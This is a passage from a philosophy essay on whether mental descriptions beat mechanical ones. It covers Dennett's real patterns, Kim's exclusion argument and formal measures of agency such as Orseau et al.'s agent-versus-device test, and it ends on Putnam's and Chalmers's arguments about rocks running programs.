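Compression can't be the whole test for having a mind, because the stone's flight is also easy to compress. The formula for its path replaces a table of heights of any length. The flight is therefore a real pattern, but the short description of it contains no desires. To show that someone has a mind, we have to show both that their behaviour is compressible and that mental terms compress it better than the alternatives do.

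A short description can also fit by coincidence, as the rule about wards fitted the cities that Joe hates. And what counts as short depends on the language. Dennett considers giving each frame its own name, and points out that naming every possible frame would require names up to 900 bits long. Such a system can't shorten every frame, but someone could still design a language with very short names for a few favourite frames and slightly longer names for the rest.

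Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, develops the idea in a way that addresses part of this. He adds the length of a rule to the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes, as we did with the 40-bit rule, and prefers the rule with the lowest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110. To keep the sums easy, he counts one bit per mistake and ignores the bits needed to say "repeat". Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. The second is the best of these three, although repeating "01101110" twice would be better still, with 8 bits and no mistakes.

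No general procedure can find the shortest possible description of every string, so the brain can't be using one. But Gładziejewski argues that the brain may approximate such a procedure. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and adjusts its picture of the world to reduce the errors. If this is right, we see doors and selves, and come to think of other people as having beliefs, because these ideas compress what reaches our eyes and ears.

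That might explain why the intentional stance comes so naturally. But Gładziejewski's patterns are in the signals an observer receives, whereas Dennett's are in what people do. Gładziejewski accepts that if a brain in a vat received the same signals as ours, the door in its virtual world would be as real as the door in front of us. People may accept this about doors, but it is much harder to accept about minds, because a good enough recording would supply all the sights and sounds of Mrs Gardner without there being any Mrs Gardner to believe anything. An answer to the Martians needs a pattern in the person, including in what she would do if things were different.

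### Stich's charge of convenience

Dennett once called himself an instrumentalist about beliefs, a word he later described as a tactical error. He meant that beliefs were tools for predicting behaviour and need not match anything inside the believer. Stich illustrates this view in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published 1981) with two imaginary robots built to behave like a woman called Mary. The first robot, Ruth, has internal processes that copy Mary's as closely as you like, while the second, Sally, runs a program that gets the same results by a quite different method. For Dennett, all of Mary's beliefs can be attributed to both robots, because the attributions predict the behaviour of all three equally well.

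Stich suspects that we could not think of ourselves as responsible for what we do if our beliefs were "mere computational conveniences" with no interesting connection to what happens in our heads. He says he can't offer much of an argument for this, and his best evidence comes from Dennett. Replying to an earlier criticism in 1980, Dennett wrote that hardly any discovery about the brain could show that people are not believers, but he allowed for a few science-fiction exceptions, such as learning that some "people" are organic puppets that Martians control from a distance. Stich asks why this should matter, since the intentional stance would predict the puppets just as well as before. If we would no longer count them as believers, there must be more to believing than being predictable in this way.

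Dennett could reply that the puppets are less predictable than they look. If we tell a puppet that it will rain, it takes an umbrella, but only if the Martian is listening and the radio link works. If we jam the signal, the puppet stands there. An interpretation that also covers these cases will attribute the belief about rain to the Martian, not to the puppet. This reply deals with the example, but Dennett would concede part of Stich's point by making it, because we have to know how the behaviour is produced before we can say whose belief it is.

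Dennett's method is to attribute the beliefs that a rational agent ought to have. Stich's other criticism is that we often don't do this, because we allow for mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he values a quarter at 23 cents or wants to cheat. We also excuse people for failing to draw conclusions. If an engineer's data implied that a factory would explode, but nobody could have shown this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, we would not say that the engineer must have believed it would explode.

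Dennett replied that people learn rules of thumb about each other's lapses, but that these are additions to a framework that assumes rationality. This is plausible for an occasional slip, but less so for the boy, who will probably get the sum wrong again tomorrow. Dennett's own account of patterns implies that predictable errors are not noise, so the best description of the boy should include his poor arithmetic. Stich therefore seems right that a good theory of belief can't treat every departure from rationality as noise.

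Dennett answers the main charge by arguing that beliefs can be both convenient and real. He compares them to centres of gravity. The Moon's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not an object inside the Moon, but we use it to learn about real forces. He contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but explains nothing. He says beliefs are real enough as long as talking about them gives us a predictive measure of the complex organs that dispose us to behave as we do. The comparison addresses the word "mere", because a description can only be this convenient if something makes it work. But a centre of gravity does not itself push or pull anything, whereas we normally think that a belief makes its owner act.

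### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought a version of the problem remains even if beliefs are real and useful. His "exclusion argument", set out in several works including *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), is about causes rather than prediction. It shows that five claims cannot all be true.

1. **Mental causation.** Beliefs sometimes cause bodily movements, such as a woman's reaching for her umbrella.
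2. **Distinctness.** A belief is not identical with any physical state, even if it depends on one.
3. **Closure.** If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. **Exclusion.** An event does not have two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him.
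5. **No overdetermination.** Ordinary movements are not like the death of the man with two bullets in him.

By closure, something in the woman's brain is sufficient to make her arm move. By distinctness, that cause is not her belief. If there is no overdetermination, the exclusion claim rules out her belief as a second cause, so mental causation is false.

Kim aimed this argument at philosophers who say that the mental depends on the physical but is distinct from it. Rather than conclude that beliefs do nothing, he would have given up the claim that beliefs and desires are distinct from physical states, because he thought we could identify a belief with whatever physical state does its job in a particular creature. He was less hopeful about identifying feelings this way. But someone who takes the stockbroker example seriously may want to keep the distinction, since the same desire for 500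 shares could go with many different physical states.

#### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo replied in a 1992 article, "Mental Causation", with the example of a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to make the pigeon peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red played no part in causing the peck. Yet the pigeon would peck at a crimson triangle too, so "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", which is too specific. "Because it was coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon would ignore a blue triangle. Yablo says that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what makes the difference and nothing more.

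Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two properties are distinct but are not rival causes in the way that two bullets are. Yablo thinks a brain state is similarly one way of having a belief. If so, the exclusion claim is false when "distinct" means only "not identical". If "distinct" means "independent", the claim may be true, but it does not apply to a belief and the brain state it depends on.

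The comparison is not exact, because scarlet and crimson differ in colour, whereas two brain states that are both ways of believing it will rain need not differ in anything to do with belief. A defender of Kim could also say that proportionality tells us which cause is most worth mentioning, not which one produces the effect. But that defender would have to say the same about red, and very few people believe that an object's being red never causes anything. Proportionality also does not guarantee that beliefs will be the better explanation. If someone trained a pigeon to peck only at scarlet, "because it was scarlet" would explain its pecking better than "because it was red". We have to find out whether a person's movements vary with her beliefs or with some finer detail of her brain.

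#### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's theory of causation, from *Making Things Happen* (2003), provides a way to do this. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by any other route. A barometer's reading falls before a storm and helps us predict it. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

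The barometer also shows that a pattern can be reliable without revealing causes. Dennett is too quick to claim, in a footnote, that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby found a causal power. His example is better than the general claim. A restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing the typeface affects the crowd less than changing the meaning. Here we are varying one thing at a time, and the size of the crowd depends on what people come to believe. The experiment with smokers worked the same way.

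We can test the woman with the umbrella in the same way. She is in her hall and believes that it will rain. We leave the clouds and the umbrella where they are, and tell her that the forecast she heard was old and the clouds will pass. If she believes us, she goes out without the umbrella. To check that the sound of our voice did not cause this, we can give her the same news in writing on another day, or say something of the same length about trains. If she leaves the umbrella whenever she stops expecting rain, and takes it when we talk about trains, her belief is making the difference.

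We can't change her belief without changing her brain, and Michael Baumgartner has used this against Woodward. He argues that a proper test would hold her brain fixed while her belief changed, which is impossible if the belief depends on her brain. Woodward answers that we should hold other possible causes fixed, but not the things that a cause itself depends on. For example, we say that heating water makes it boil, even though we can't raise its temperature while keeping all its molecules moving exactly as before. Woodward's answer seems right as an account of how scientists test for causes, but Kim's defenders can still object that it assumes brains and beliefs don't compete as causes, which they deny.

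If we may change the woman's brain, we may also change the inside of the stone, as long as its mass, motion and surroundings stay the same. We can rearrange its crystals or warm it by a few degrees, and, ignoring air resistance, it will still land 10 metres from the cliff. If we throw it faster, it will land further out, but Newton's law already covers the change in speed. There is nothing left to change that could count as changing what the stone wants.

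Passing this test is not enough for having beliefs. A candle under a thermostat changes what the thermostat does by changing its internal state, so we still need something like Bennett's unity condition. But the test shows why desires would help explain what the woman does and not what the stone does, even if a complete physics covered both. Suppose she slips off the cliff at 5 m/s herself. If she passes a branch, her desire to be back at the top will help explain why she grabs at it. If there is no branch, her centre of mass will follow the same parabola as the stone's, ignoring air resistance, whatever she wants.

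## Measuring whether an agent description beats a mechanical one

In the cases so far, whether a mental description does better than a mechanical one has been a matter of judgement. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, using a record of its inputs and actions at each step.

They describe a device as a map from inputs to outputs. What it does next may depend on everything that has happened to it so far, and partly on chance, but the description mentions no goal. They describe an agent by its goal, and assume that it usually takes whichever action would best achieve that goal. They accept that anyone can describe any physical system in either way, so they ask which description predicts its behaviour better. (They set the design stance aside.)

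They first apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. A desire to reach the ground does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so physics is the better explanation. The thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule that starts the heating below a set temperature is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room near that temperature. Their game-playing computer is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and they consider only the part that suggests a move without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

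However, we can predict a move from the short description only if we can work out which moves are likely to win. Orseau and colleagues consider counting computing time as well as length against each description, but if the agent's planning is left out of the count, almost everything may look like an agent. One remedy they suggest is to count the length of the goal twice. If computing time is not counted at all, the agent description can beat the device description by no more than the fixed length of the planner, however long we watch. This is because a program that plans is itself a device, so adding the planner to any agent description turns it into a device description.

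### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter steers a triangle up, down, left or right, one square at a time.

The device description predicts each move from two facts: which way the triangle last moved, and what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons). This makes 24 possible situations. If the triangle has been in a situation n times and moved up on k of them, the probability that it will move up next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4). If the triangle always makes the same move in a situation, the probability of that move rises from 1/4 to 2/5 to 1/2, and so on, but it starts at 1/4 in every new situation.

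Under the agent description, the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons and knows the way. For each balloon, the researchers calculate the best moves from every square. The triangle may still make mistakes, so if k of its n moves so far were among the best for a given balloon, the probability that its next move will also be a best one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If several moves tie for best, they share this probability.

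Each description's score is its negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's actual moves. Lower scores are better. A description that gave the four directions equal probability would score about 1.39 per move, the natural logarithm of 4.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.000001 |
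| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.000001 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves had a probability of e^−18.16 under the device description, or about 1 in 77 million. Under the agent description they had a probability of e^−11.31, or about 1 in 82,000. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but the second is e^6.85, or about 944, times the first. Orseau and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule

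P(agent) = 944 / (944 + 1) ≈ 0.999.

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, although its route was nearly twice as long as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. The circling triangle moves so unlike something heading for a balloon that the agent description does worse than guessing, which would score 34.7.

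Guessing would score 138.6 on the random moves, so neither description is any good. The method still gives "device" a probability of 92% because it has to divide all the probability between the two descriptions. That probability therefore shows only which description is better. To see whether either is useful, we have to compare their scores with the score for guessing.

In a sixth trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent can have only one goal, this looks very inept, and the agent description scores 92.14 against 64.49 for the device, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal with a penalty, its score improved to 30.30. A change at step 20 adds about 4.4 to the score, which divides the odds for "agent" by 84. Because every change carries a penalty, we can't explain away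 every failure by assuming one, as we could with Dennett's lectern.

### What the observer has to supply

The wall-following triangle scored badly as an agent partly because the four balloons were the only goals considered. Orseau and colleagues think it seems less like an agent once we hear the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", though they admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. Their calculation could not test that goal, but it would probably have predicted the triangle's moves less well than the rule anyway. In open space every direction avoids the walls equally well, so we would have to guess which way the triangle will go, whereas the rule gives a single answer.

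The equal starting probabilities are also a choice. Suppose someone thought beforehand that only one moving shape in a thousand was an agent. After the straight trip, she would multiply her odds of 1 to 999 by 944 and conclude that the triangle was still slightly more likely to be a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their result a subjective probability. This suits the evidential reading of the explanatory test, since people with different background knowledge can have reason to believe different things. It suits the constitutive reading less well, since on that reading it should not matter who is watching. More straight trips from different places would overcome almost any starting probability, but they would not determine which goals and which kinds of device to consider.

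The trials also tell us nothing about beliefs, because the agent description assumes that the triangle knows where everything is. If someone secretly moved a balloon and the triangle went to the old place, the calculation would record a string of bad moves. (The general theory allows for ignorant agents, but the trials do not include any.)

### The ball and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, use a thought experiment to show why someone might need beliefs as well as goals. They imagine a scientist who has no psychological concepts and can reason only about how physical objects move. She receives a strange blob, 1 cm across, and a machine that repeatedly runs the same trial.

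At the start of each trial, the machine puts the blob at a fixed spot on the floor and releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope. Within 5 seconds, the ball drops out of one of two chutes 10 cm apart. A line on the floor runs midway between them. After 6 seconds, the scientist learns which chute the ball came out of and when, as well as the blob's final position and top speed, but not its route. In more than 90% of trials, the blob is under the same chute as the ball within 5 seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed.

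She now wants to predict which side of the line the blob will be on after 3 seconds. Suppose it starts on the line, 5 cm from each chute, and can move at up to 2 cm per second. After 3 seconds, it has 2 seconds left, so it must be within 4 cm of the chute where it will finish, which puts it at least 1 cm over the line on that side. After only 2 seconds, it could still be up to 1 cm on the wrong side. McGregor and Chrisley call this kind of prediction "temporal interpolation", because she infers the middle of the blob's path from its beginning and end.

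The regularities don't have to be perfect. In an appendix, they suppose that the ball goes where its release should send it 99% of the time, and that the blob matches the ball 90% of the time. In the worst case, all the blob's mismatches happen in the half of the trials where the ball should fall left, which makes up 20% of that half. Allowing for the ball's own errors as well, the blob still goes left in at least 78% of those trials.

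In principle, the scientist could leave out where the ball ends up. The angle and speed of its release determine which chute it reaches, so she could list every combination of angle and speed after which the blob goes left. But the slope is so rugged that the list would be long and look arbitrary, whereas "the blob goes where the ball will fall" is short. If the ball always fell on the side the machine released it towards, the two descriptions would be equally short, and she would gain nothing by mentioning where it ended up.

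So far, she has attributed something like a goal to the blob, but nothing like a belief. For all she knows, a force like magnetism draws the blob to the ball. Someone who reasoned about people this way would fail the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists give to young children. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and Anne moves it to another box. If we asked this person where Sally will look when she comes back, he would assume that Sally will end up with her marble, so he would point to the box where it is now.

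#### Adding beliefs

The scientist then learns that the slope is inside a lead-lined box, which hangs in a vacuum, and that the box's open front closes soon after the ball is released. Once the front has closed, she switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. Anything that affects the blob has to reach its surface first, and she has good reason to think that the lead and the vacuum block every effect of the field. The blob should therefore move towards chute 1, exactly as it would have without the field. If it always went where the ball was going to fall, it would move towards chute 2 instead.

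If it does, she has correctly predicted a failure using only statistics about successes. To do this, she had to work out what would bring the blob to the ball if there were no magnetic field. McGregor and Chrisley suggest that this imagined situation plays the role of a belief, and meeting the ball plays the role of a goal. Their general principle is that if an unusual situation affects an object in exactly the same way as an ordinary one, we should expect the object to do in both whatever would produce its usual result in the ordinary situation. Bennett's fox digs at rustling leaves for the same reason. McGregor and Chrisley's principle is more precise than Bennett's "relevantly similar", because we can use physics to determine whether two situations have the same effects at an object's surface.

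They also criticise Dennett's story about the Martian who was amazed by a human's prediction. A Martian who could only calculate forwards would be just as amazed if a human predicted that a rock rolling down a rugged slope would cross a line painted halfway down. The human sees nothing for the rock to get stuck on, and infers that it will cross the line on its way to the bottom. The Martian's amazement is therefore not evidence that the thing whose behaviour was predicted has a mind.

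But the rock is also a problem for McGregor and Chrisley's own argument. Suppose someone opens a pit at the foot of the slope while the rock is still rolling. The rock will still cross the painted line, as if it wanted to reach the bottom and falsely believed that the way was clear. It seems to meet their conditions for a belief-like explanation: it usually ends up at the bottom, knowing this is the easiest way to predict where it will be earlier, and the pit can't affect it until it gets there. The best reason to treat the blob differently is that "rocks roll downhill until something stops them" covers the rock with or without the pit, just as briefly and without a goal or a belief. McGregor and Chrisley set up the blob example so that the scientist has no such rule. They deliberately do not say whether the blob itself has beliefs.

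### Consistency without comparison

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's workings are consistent with its being a rational agent, without comparing that description with a mechanical one. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. The interpreter assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, expressed as probabilities, about something hidden. When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state whose assigned belief is exactly the one Bayes' rule gives. Its output must also be the best action for some goal, given that belief.

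Their example is a machine that stores one number, m, between 0 and 1. The interpreter reads m as the machine's confidence that something hidden is in state A and not state B. Suppose m is 0.5. According to the interpretation, after the machine's next action the probability of A is 0.45, and a certain signal is 90% likely if A holds and 40% likely if B does. If the signal arrives, the probability of A should rise to

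(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

When the machine receives this signal, its own rule, which involves no beliefs, replaces m with 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60). If m is 0.5, this also gives 0.648, so the interpretation passes the check.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true, so the hidden states those beliefs are about don't have to exist. They even let us interpret a machine with no outputs as modelling the effects of its "actions".

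McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for every deterministic system, there is some combination of a goal and beliefs for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. A test of whether behaviour is consistent with some goal and beliefs therefore cannot exclude any deterministic system. We can always say that the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever behaves differently, even if the system is a thrown stone following its parabola.

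Two sensible interpretations can also explain the same choice. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of having already won a game, in which case she is in room X, where pressing button A would win it again. Otherwise she is in room Y, where pressing button B would win it for the first time. She can't tell the rooms apart, and only the first win counts, so she should press B. An observer could say that she thinks she is probably in X and wants to win at least once, or that she is sure she is in Y. Pressing B is the best choice under either interpretation.

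McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it means that things that aren't agents can also behave in the best way to reach some goal. But comparing agent and device descriptions can meet this challenge. If the list of goals had included every goal of the form "in each situation, move as this table says" as well as the four balloons, the agent description of the circling triangle would have scored about as well as the device description, but no better, because these extra goals are the device descriptions with "wants to" added. An agent description can score better only if its goal is simpler than the table of movements it predicts, as the magenta balloon was when the triangle went straight to it.

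McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet be used to determine which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer may depend on the limits on an agent's memory and reasoning. The framework also doesn't capture how an agent thinks of something. For example, it does not distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

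### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so Orseau and colleagues' method might wrongly count it as an agent, even though the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues also point out that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already too short for a goal to describe it more briefly.

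They illustrate their definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned this will choose left.

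Similar experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenters make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent on this definition. If someone converted the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn from rewards, which would need retraining to adapt to such a change. Like Dretske, they trace a simple device's purpose to the process that made it.

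The definition is more demanding than Bennett's unity condition. His "frozen" creatures could meet that condition, but they would keep following their fixed routines after their actions stopped working. The definition also requires that the system has a chance to find out about the change. A driver whose steering was suddenly reversed would turn the wrong way at first, and nobody would conclude that he had no goals. We therefore have to decide how long to wait and what would count as informing the system. Informing people is easy because we can tell them, and informing mice is possible because we can repeat the trial.

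Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that every agent responds perfectly to every change, which no real mouse does, and that only an agent's decisions adapt to changes in this way. The proof therefore cannot establish that adapting is enough to make something an agent, because that is already one of its assumptions.

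### Scoring a goal against guesswork

Two of the same researchers later helped to develop a measure that gives a score instead of a yes or no, partly because of concerns about AI systems that pursue harmful goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing. Suppose a mouse can go towards or away from some cheese, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model that predicts it best expects it to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the mouse does is

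0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

For a guess between two options it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues say we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

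This compares the goal with guesswork rather than with a good mechanical description, so it isn't the explanatory test. A thermostat that always switches the heating the right way would also get the maximum score. Even a falling stone would score well if we treated its direction at each moment as a choice between up, down, left and right. We still need something like the device description to rule it out.

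Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their examples are weaker objections than they seem. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so we can't tell a mouse that is seeking black holes from one that is wandering about. By MacDermott and colleagues' definition, both should score zero. That is reasonable if the score measures our evidence that the mouse has the goal, because here we have none.

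A stronger objection is that we can describe the same goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. We can separate some of these goals with further trials, as Bennett suggested for the animal that snaps at flies. But we can always think of a more specific goal that fits every trial we have run, such as getting cheese only on weekdays. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

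*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that a goal can explain nearly any system with inputs and outputs. We therefore need a further principle to pick out the systems that meaningfully have goals, and according to the paper the choice of principle is arbitrary. Somebody does have to choose, but preferring short descriptions that predict well is not arbitrary in the way that preferring goals about Tuesdays would be, and we can choose this principle before we see what a system does. The choice will matter most in close cases such as the thermostat. Only a very strange principle would make the circling triangle an agent, because its moves are hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device description.

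*A Matter of Time* (2026) tries to ground goals in the system instead of the observer. It holds that someone outside a machine usually specifies its goal, whereas an organism's goals come from its need to maintain the conditions that keep it going. A goat must find water to survive, but a stone can last a thousand years without doing anything. This would give us a reason, independent of our convenience, to consider some goals before others. However, the paper also holds that a system can restore itself after disturbances without being an agent, and that an agent must also adjust to what has not happened yet. To find out whether a goat is doing this when it sets off for a stream, we would still have to compare that explanation with a simple reaction to thirst and the smell of water.

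## Whether fitting a mental description is enough for having a mind

If a mental description predicts what a thing does better than any mechanical description of similar length, we have some reason to think it has a mind. Dennett goes further and says that being predictable in this way, reliably and in great detail, is all there is to being a believer. Other philosophers have described things that seem to fit a mental description but have no mind. In some of these cases the description fits only what happened on one occasion, and in others it would fit whatever happened.

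### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that much work in cognitive science and AI assumes that anything that runs the right program has a mind. If that assumption is true and Putnam's argument works, a rock has a mind too. Putnam took this as a reason to give up the assumption.

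Suppose the program controls a simple traffic light. It cycles through three states, red, green and amber, changing once a minute. We watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, which is plausible because radiation and gravity from its surroundings are always altering it slightly. We can therefore name the range of states it passes through in each minute and match each name to one of the program's states.

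| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 |
| Program | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

We now say that the rock is "red" whenever it is in r1, r4 or r7, "green" whenever it is in r2 or r5, and "amber" whenever it is in r3 or r6. By these definitions, it has gone through the program's states in the right order. We could do the same with any other program of this kind and any other object that never repeats itself. Searle similarly claimed that we could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

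*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who have replied to arguments like this one. An obvious reply is that "r1, r4 or r7" is not a genuine physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this reply, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. He argues instead that the rock isn't running the program, because it has only gone through one sequence that the program could produce.

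A red traffic light will turn green however it became red. But if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have been slightly cooler, so it might not have been in r2, and the table gives us no reason to count its new state as green. (Putnam argued that r1 did determine r2, but to show this he had to include everything that reached the rock from outside during the second minute.) A program may also have states that never come up. If we add an "off" state, from which the light always goes to red, the table doesn't show which physical state of the rock that would be, or what the rock would do next.

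#### The clock and the dial

Chalmers then shows that a slightly more complicated rock avoids both problems. Suppose it contains a "clock", a part that goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it. Radioactive decay might provide one. Suppose it also contains a "dial", a part that stays in whichever of its many states we put it in. Marks on the rock's surface would do. We can then match each combination of clock state and dial state to a state of the program.

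| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | red | green | amber | red |
| Dial at 2 | off | red | green | amber |

The dial is in fact at 1, so the rock is never off. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the rock would have been off and then gone to red, as the program requires. We can add dial settings for programs with more unused states. Chalmers also needs a clock that never runs out. The rock now follows the program even in circumstances that did not arise.

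Chalmers concludes that programs without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Such a program can only go through a single series of states until it repeats. A wind-up toy could go through the same series of states as a person does in a lifetime, but it could not do anything else.

Another problem with the rock's table, unrelated to inputs, is that we have to keep adding lines to it. A real traffic light needs a key with only three lines, matching the top lamp to red, the middle one to amber and the bottom one to green. We can write this key before we switch the light on, and it will still be right in a year. The original rock's table needs a new line every minute, or 525,600 a year. To fill in each line, we have to see what state the rock is in and work out for ourselves which state the program should have reached. If the program multiplied large numbers, we would have to do the multiplication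 before we could say that the rock had done it.

This is the same mistake as saying that a stone wanted the ledge because it came to rest there, or choosing a lectern's beliefs to suit a lectern. The rock's table is no shorter than a list of what the rock did, so it does not reveal a real pattern. The clock and the dial make the table reliable but not informative, because we still have to run the program ourselves to fill it in.

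#### Inputs, memory and parts

A program is harder to find in a rock if it takes inputs. Suppose a traffic light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button. The rock's clock moves on whether or not anybody presses the button, so the rock can't stay in the state that stands for green until somebody does.

An object can get round this too by recording every input, so that each possible history of button presses leaves it in a different state. We can then match each history to the state the program would have reached. Chalmers shows that any object with such a record and a dial runs every program whose outputs match its own. For example, one program might print 0 whatever number we enter, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. A device that always prints 0 would count as running both if it had a dial and kept a list of our entries. Similarly,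 any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would count as running the same program if each carried a dial and a video camera. The view that minds depend on their inner programs would then amount to little more than the view that minds depend on behaviour.

Chalmers's solution is to consider programs whose states have parts. The state of a brain, for example, consists of the states of billions of neurons, each of which affects some of the others. To run such a program, an object must have a separate physical region for each part, and the regions must affect each other as the program specifies, whatever combination of states they are in. A list of past inputs in one corner of a device does not meet this condition. An object could still meet it artificially if every region kept a record of the state of every other region. But with three regions the records would triple in length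 at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers thinks even this impossible object should not count as running the program, but he admits that his definition does not exclude it.

In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarises a challenge to functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever states play certain causal roles. The challenge is that a functional description either fits any complex system or only describes behaviour. In a 2009 article, he argued that functionalists can answer this, but only by giving up some of their claim that functional descriptions are independent of physical details. He also found a problem with the requirement that parts should work in every combination. A brain changes physically as it ages, and we would not expect it to work properly if one part were in its childhood state and the rest were in their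 old-age state. But relaxing the requirement to allow for this also makes it easier for strange systems to meet.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop objects to relying on counterfactuals at all. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program does while it runs. This weaker claim would be enough to cause trouble if a person's current mental state depended only on what is happening in her now. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in someone's brain that is not in use at the moment changes what her brain would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it could change what she is experiencing.

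The puzzle is much less troubling for beliefs than for experiences. A woman who stays in all day may still believe that it will rain, and part of what makes this true is that she would take an umbrella if she went out. If we blocked every connection through which her belief could affect anything, it would no longer be clear that she had it.

### Block's look-up machine

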